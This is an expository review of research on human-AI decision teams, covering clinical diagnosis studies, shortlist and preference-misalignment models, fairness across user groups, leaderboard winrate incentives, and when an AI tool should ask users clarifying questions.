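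Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, found the same pattern in seven clinical datasets. Clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final diagnosis. In three datasets, the final diagnoses were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's, and in all three the clinicians' first diagnoses were more accurate than the AI's. In the other four, the AI was 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate than the clinicians alone, and the accuracy of the final diagnoses fell between the two.

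Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts suggest that clinicians mostly needed to listen to the AI more, at least when it disagreed with a diagnosis they had already given. Across the four failures, clinicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 86% of the time, while those who had been wrong when the AI was right switched only 34% of the time. Asking for a diagnosis first may protect people from anchoring on the AI's answer, but it may also make them hold on to their mistakes. The comparison between failures and successes is imperfect because all four failures used a simulated AI, while two of the three successes used a real one.

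The 2022 model lets the weight on each partner vary by regime, although Campagner and colleagues describe it as fixed. A fixed weight is one of the cases in which Donahue and colleagues proved complementarity impossible. A better objection is to the model's assumption that the combined loss lies between the partners' losses. In the spinal X-ray data, the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 14 judgements, yet the final answer was right in 10 of them. Seeing a second opinion, even a wrong one, seems to have made some clinicians think again. This dataset also had the largest gain, 9 points, but it was the smallest, with 288 judgements.

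The experiment closest to the shortlist model is in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that included science, long documents and spotting deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so the assisted participants led by less than one question out of the 122 tested. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not a statistically significant change.

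Xu and colleagues also chose between the person's answer and the model's based on how confident each was, which scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even choosing perfectly between them would have scored only about 78%. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, which made it hard to tell when to use the person's answer. In the 2022 paper's terms, the weight on the person barely rose where the person had the advantage.

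Building models whose errors differ from people's could help, but *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that prompting models to err differently from people had limited effect in real-world forecasting tasks.

Donahue also co-wrote a broader framework with seven researchers from fields including cognitive science and medicine. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2026) organises teamwork around reasoning, memory and attention. For example, an AI might scan large amounts of data for anomalies while people judge the ambiguous ones. The researchers recommend setting thresholds for when the AI should hand over a case and training people to question its output.

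The framework contains no new experiment or mathematical model. Gonzalez and colleagues agree with the 2022 theory that the gains are largest where people and AI make different errors, and they acknowledge that AI alone often does best on well-defined tasks. They call the evidence for complementarity mixed and note that much of it comes from laboratories and small trials.

### As models overtake people

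In the 2022 model, complementarity is impossible once an algorithm is at least as good as people in every regime, but it can disappear much earlier. Suppose that in scenario 3 a new version of the algorithm cuts its loss in regime 2 from 0.8 to 0.4. Doctors are still better there, at 0.35. With the same weights, the team's average loss improves from 0.45 to 0.40, but the algorithm's own average is now 0.30. Even if doctors always relied on whichever was better in each regime, the team's average would fall only to 0.275.

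The data from Xu and colleagues already look much like this. Their participants' majority answer beat GPT-5-mini on only one of nine question sets, a test of spotting deception, by 83.3% to 81.7%. The participants weren't specialists, though, and GPT-5-mini wasn't a leading model.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They modelled how people use advice, whereas the 2022 paper takes the weights as given. In their model, people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they know, even when both draw on the same evidence, so they count that evidence twice. If people don't get better at using AI while AI keeps improving, AI alone eventually makes better decisions than the team. When the person and the AI share a lot of information, the team may never decide better than either would alone.

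People may still have something to add. An algorithm that is better on every broad class of cases may be worse on the few where a patient has told the doctor something that isn't in the record. If doctors could recognise those cases, treating them as a separate regime would make complementarity possible again. The person's and the algorithm's errors can also cancel out, which the 2022 model excludes. In the shortlist model, a slightly less accurate person can still improve on the algorithm.

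There may be reasons other than accuracy to keep a person in charge. Gonzalez and colleagues want people to keep authority over consequential decisions because an AI cannot be held responsible for them. The dominance result doesn't refute that argument, but it implies that human control could make decisions less accurate, which would harm patients.

If the algorithm were strictly better than the doctor in every regime, complementarity and shared benefit would also no longer conflict. Every group would do better than with an unaided doctor, as long as the doctor gave the algorithm some weight, but the team would no longer beat the algorithm.

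## Can users gain from AI models that differ from them and from one another?

In the shortlist model, the doctor and the algorithm both make mistakes, but they agree on which diagnosis would be best. People choosing a film or a route may want something different from what the software ranks highest. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025), which Donahue co-wrote, extends the model to such cases. "Misaligned" here means only that the algorithm's true ranking of the options differs from the user's, not that the algorithm is hostile or deceptive. Misalignment is also separate from noise, which can lead a user who truly prefers one route to pick another by mistake.

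In one example, Alice's true ranking of three routes is 1, 2, 3. When she chooses alone, she mistakenly picks route 2 10% of the time and otherwise picks route 1. A map app that used the same ranking and suggested two routes would offer 1 and 2, so she would still be wrong 10% of the time. An app that ranked route 3 above route 2 would offer 1 and 3, and Alice would always pick route 1 because route 2 would no longer be an option.

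The same thing can happen when the algorithm makes random mistakes too. Take the earlier example with three options, a shortlist of two and *φ* = 1, where a user alone finds the best option 67% of the time. Suppose only the best option has any value. The model then gives these results:

| Algorithm's true order | User picks option 1 |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 74% |
| 1, 2, 3 (the user's own order) | 69% |
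| 3, 1, 2 | 63% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 56% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 27% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 25% |

Song and colleagues proved that this pattern holds for any number of options. The best algorithm puts the user's favourite first and the rest in the reverse of the user's order, while the worst puts the favourite last and the rest in the user's order.

Their first theorem compares two algorithms that differ only in the order of two options. One ranks the pair as the user does, and the other reverses it. Reversing the pair puts the better option on the shortlist less often and the worse one more often. The worse one is easier to reject, so the user becomes more likely to pick any of the remaining options. The user gains if both options in the pair are worthless, but loses if the better one is the user's favourite.

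For options in between, the result depends on the user's accuracy. Suppose three options are worth 10, 2 and 1, and the shortlist contains the first two. Replacing the second option with the third raises the expected value from 7.85 to 8.60 for a user with *φ* = 1, but lowers it from 6.20 to 5.87 for a user with *φ* = 0.1, who finds the best option only 37% of the time alone. The less accurate user can barely tell the options apart, so the change mostly makes their mistakes worse. In general, misalignment helps when the user is reasonably accurate, another option is worth far more than the two disputed ones, and those two are far apart in the user's ranking. It hurts when the user is very inaccurate or both disputed options are nearly as good as the best.

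Song and colleagues infer that designers shouldn't always personalize an algorithm fully, and that users may sometimes do better by limiting personalization. But misalignment helps only when the algorithm agrees with the user about the best options and disagrees about the others, so a designer who wanted to create it would still need to know what the user likes most.

### One algorithm for many users

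When one algorithm serves people with different tastes, the designer has to decide whose welfare counts. If the goal is the highest average utility, the best algorithm has no noise. A noisy algorithm picks a shortlist at random, so the average utility it produces is an average over the shortlists it might show. At least one of those shortlists must do as well as that average, and the designer can always show that one instead.

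Finding the best list is NP-hard, because the value of an option depends on what else is on the list. For example, if two options are each some users' favourite but those users easily confuse them, showing both wastes a place. The problem is less difficult in practice. Song and colleagues solved cases with 20 options and up to 720 types of user in under three minutes.

Maximizing average welfare may leave some users worse off. If 99% of users share one ranking and 1% have completely different preferences, the designer maximizes welfare by following the majority, and the minority may do worse than they would alone. Song and colleagues therefore also considered uplift, where every type of user does better with the algorithm than without it. Uplift is weaker than complementarity in that users don't have to beat the algorithm, but stronger in that it rules out making one group worse off to help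 the rest.

A little randomness in the algorithm can make uplift possible. In the proof, three equally common types of user each have a different favourite, the algorithm shortlists two options, and users choose almost at random. With 20 options, each user alone finds their favourite about 5% of the time. A noiseless algorithm always shows the same two favourites, so two types succeed about half the time and the third never does. If the algorithm is noisy enough to rank the three favourites first with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the types' success rates are about 38%, 28% and 16%. Every type now does better than alone, although the average success rate falls from 33% to 27%.

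This works because the users are so poor at choosing alone. A user who finds the favourite 67% of the time without help can't gain unless the algorithm shows it more than 67% of the time, and a little noise won't achieve that for a 1% minority. A longer shortlist may work better. Song and colleagues proved that when only favourites have value, showing everybody's favourite achieves uplift without noise, provided the list leaves out at least one option.

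They also used about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi to simulate a menu of three kinds chosen from five. Across most levels of user accuracy, the menu with the highest welfare benefited substantially fewer people than one that followed the most common ranking. Once users were accurate enough, every tested menu benefited a smaller share of people. The researchers simulated the users' mistakes because the data cannot separate errors from differences in taste.

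This work overlaps with pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems serve people with differing preferences. Much of that field draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, for example by voting. It usually assumes that people know their own preferences and can report them. Song and colleagues consider that fairly reasonable for political opinions but less so for choosing films or writing everyday emails. If people misjudge their own preferences, following their reported rankings more closely may not help them most.

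Researchers who use voting methods often look for an outcome that represents a group, while those who study uplift compare each person's result with what they would have achieved alone. Song and colleagues still need to know how preferences are distributed in the population, which people try to learn through voting and surveys. They also assume that all users are equally picky, so everyone values a favourite by the same amount, and that the order of a shortlist doesn't affect the choice.

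### When a better model makes users worse off

Users can also choose between several AI models. Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, modelled a market in which each model gives an answer of some value on each task. A user, or a router (software that directs each request to a model), picks one answer. The probability of picking an answer worth *v* is proportional to

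e^(*v*/*β*)

where *β* measures noise. With very little noise, the user nearly always picks the best answer, and with a great deal, the choice is almost random. Mistakes are most likely between answers of similar value.

Improving a model can therefore harm users. Suppose *β* = 1 and two models give answers worth 5 and 1. Users pick the weaker answer 1.8% of the time, and their expected utility is 4.93. If the weaker model's answer improves from 1 to 4, users pick it 27% of the time, and their expected utility falls to 4.73. The weaker answer is much better than before, but users mistake it for the best one far more often. If it improves to 5, the harm disappears because both answers are equally good.

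Adding a model can also harm users, even if it is better overall than every existing one. Suppose one model is worth 10 on the first of two tasks and 0 on the second, and another is the reverse. Users can get almost 20 in total by choosing well. A third model worth 6 on each task has the highest total value, 12, but it lowers users' total utility to about 19.9 because they sometimes choose it over the better model for the task.

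Donahue and Raghavan proved that these problems also arise under many selection rules other than their formula. Their proof covers rules that depend only on the values of the answers, change smoothly with those values, and never make a rival more likely to be picked when an answer improves. No such rule can guarantee both that improving a model never hurts users and that adding one never does. For additions to be harmless, users must never pick a new answer that is worse than all the others. But as that answer improves, users must at some point start to pick it some of the time while it is still the worst, which hurts them.

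*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) also found that adding a model can lower user welfare, but for a different reason. In its example, two competing platforms each choose a model to offer. When a uniformly strong model becomes available, both switch to it, and users with minority tastes lose the model that suited them better.

### Rewarding the right kind of improvement

Developers may care less about users' utility than about winrate, the probability that users choose their model's answer over competitors' answers. Winrate can represent market share or rank on a leaderboard such as LMArena.

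Suppose there are two tasks, an existing model is worth 5 on each, and a developer can divide 12 units of value between the tasks in a new model. With *β* = 1, the two simplest strategies give:

| New model's values | Average winrate | Users' total welfare | Total weighted winrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 0.73 | 11.46 | 8.77 |
| 12 and 0 | 0.50 | 16.96 | 11.99 |

Before the new model arrives, users get 10. An even split lets the new model narrowly beat its rival on both tasks, and no other split has a higher winrate. But users gain only 1.46, because they already had answers worth 5 on each task and now usually get answers worth 6. If the new model specializes, users gain 6.96, because they can use it for the first task and its rival for the second. Specializing helps only users who switch between models, since somebody who used only the new model would get 12 either way.

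Winrate discourages specialization only when the new model is strong. If the model had only 8 units to divide, an even split would lose on both tasks and have a winrate of 0.27, compared with 0.48 for putting everything into one. Once a model is well ahead on a task, improving it further there wins few extra users, so the developer gains more by improving it elsewhere.

Donahue and Raghavan instead proposed rewarding weighted winrate, which multiplies a model's probability of being chosen by the value of its answer. This is somewhat like revenue, which depends on both the number of sales and the price. In the example, the specialized model has the higher weighted winrate, 11.99 against 8.77.

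They proved that a sufficiently strong entrant will equalize its chances across tasks under ordinary winrate, and that weighted winrate gives users strictly higher welfare for any entrant that strong. In the example, the proof applies from 20 units. It doesn't cover the entrant with 12, but weighted winrate helps there too.

Weighted winrate doesn't match users' interests perfectly. A developer who maximizes it may specialize in the task where the new model is most likely to be chosen, even if users would gain more from specialization in another task. Weighted winrate also gives zero reward to both a worthless answer and no answer, although a worthless answer can distract users. In the example, the new model's answers on the second task reduce users' utility there from 5 to 4.97.

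Donahue and Raghavan also studied small changes to two existing models. Under ordinary winrate, both developers always want to improve on the same task, the one where users are most evenly divided, because one model's gain in winrate is the other's loss. Users would do better if they improved on different tasks. Weighted winrate encourages this if the models are already specialized enough. Weighted winrate can do worse than ordinary winrate only when one model is so far behind that improving it on either task would hurt users.

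In the 26 February 2026 version of their paper, they tested the theory with simulated user choices on MT-Bench-101, a benchmark that scores models on 13 conversational tasks. Some combinations of models did better than any single model, but the best combination became smaller as choices became noisier. When they compared every pair of models, weighted winrate never led to a worse change in welfare than ordinary winrate.

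In another test, they added a new model to a market with the three weakest models in the data. The new model had 120 points to divide among thirteen tasks, with a maximum of 10 on each. The split with the highest winrate gave every task between 6.06 and 10 points. The split with the highest weighted winrate gave 10 points to each of twelve tasks and none to the thirteenth. The best split for users was the same, except that the model would decline to answer on the thirteenth task.

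These experiments illustrate the theory more than they test it independently. Donahue and Raghavan chose the total of 120 to make the predicted patterns appear. With the cap, "specializing" meant being excellent at nearly everything. They also left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which outperformed the others on most tasks, because choosing between models is trivial when one dominates. The results therefore offer little evidence about a market with one clear leader.

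To use weighted winrate, a leaderboard would have to measure how good each answer is as well as which answer people prefer. It could collect scores from 1 to 10 or star ratings. But people are often inaccurate when they score quality, which is one reason leaderboards use comparisons. An answer's value may also vary between users and between requests of the same type, whereas in the model each answer has a single value per task. Donahue and Raghavan acknowledge that another mechanism might work better if ratings are too noisy or expensive.

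Developers may also specialize without a new reward. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) lets developers differ in how efficiently they can improve each capability, whereas Donahue and Raghavan's entrant can move value freely between tasks. Developers with the same strengths can end up building the same kind of model. But in one example, two developers are each four times as productive as their rival on a different task, and each invests only in the task it is better at, even though both are maximizing winrate.

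Raman and colleagues also examined data from LMArena and from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models. Developers improved most in categories where they lagged behind, but they kept some of their own strengths. The top of the ranking became more crowded, and usage spread across more developers. These findings are evidence that models can compete for wins without becoming interchangeable. The models may still be less specialized than users would want, a problem that weighted winrate is meant to fix.

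### When a tool should ask a question

A single model can also adapt to different users by asking what they want. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) studied when asking is worth the user's time. A request to plan a holiday, for example, leaves many choices open, and a chatbot must either ask about them or guess.

In their model, each user has a yes-or-no preference on *n* choices. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite typical preferences, and each user departs from their group's pattern on any given choice with probability *p*. The tool is given these patterns but not the user's group. Answering a question lowers the user's utility by as much as a correct guess raises it, so the user's utility is the number of choices the tool gets right without asking.

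With ten choices and two equally large groups, a tool that asks nothing gets five right on average. If *p* is 0.1, one question usually reveals the group, and the tool then gets an average of 7.4 of the other nine right. A second question reduces utility to 6.6. If *p* is 0.4, one answer reveals so little about the group that asking for it lowers utility from 5 to 4.7, so it is better to ask nothing.

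Guessing may also give higher average utility than asking when one group is much larger. With *p* = 0.1 and 90% of users in one group, guessing that everyone belongs to the majority gives an average utility of 8.2, while asking one question gives 7.4. But with that guess, majority users get nine choices right and minority users get only one.

Park and colleagues then gave more weight to the users who do worst. A little extra weight can justify asking more questions, but as the weight grows, the best number of questions eventually falls again. In their main model, asking about everything gives every user the same utility, zero. An inequality-averse tool may instead hedge by combining choices typical of both groups. Greater concern for fairness doesn't always lead to more questions or more varied outputs.

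The pattern was different in a test with 5,000 people's preferences over ten kinds of sushi, where each question reduced a user's utility by only 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four when only average utility mattered, and it rose to nine and then ten as inequality counted for more. Asking all ten questions still leaves each user with a utility of 7 out of 10.

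The main model assumes that the exact distribution of preferences is available to the tool, that questions are equally burdensome for everyone, and that users answer correctly. The users in Song and colleagues' model make mistakes about their own preferences, so they would sometimes give the wrong answer, which would make each question less useful.
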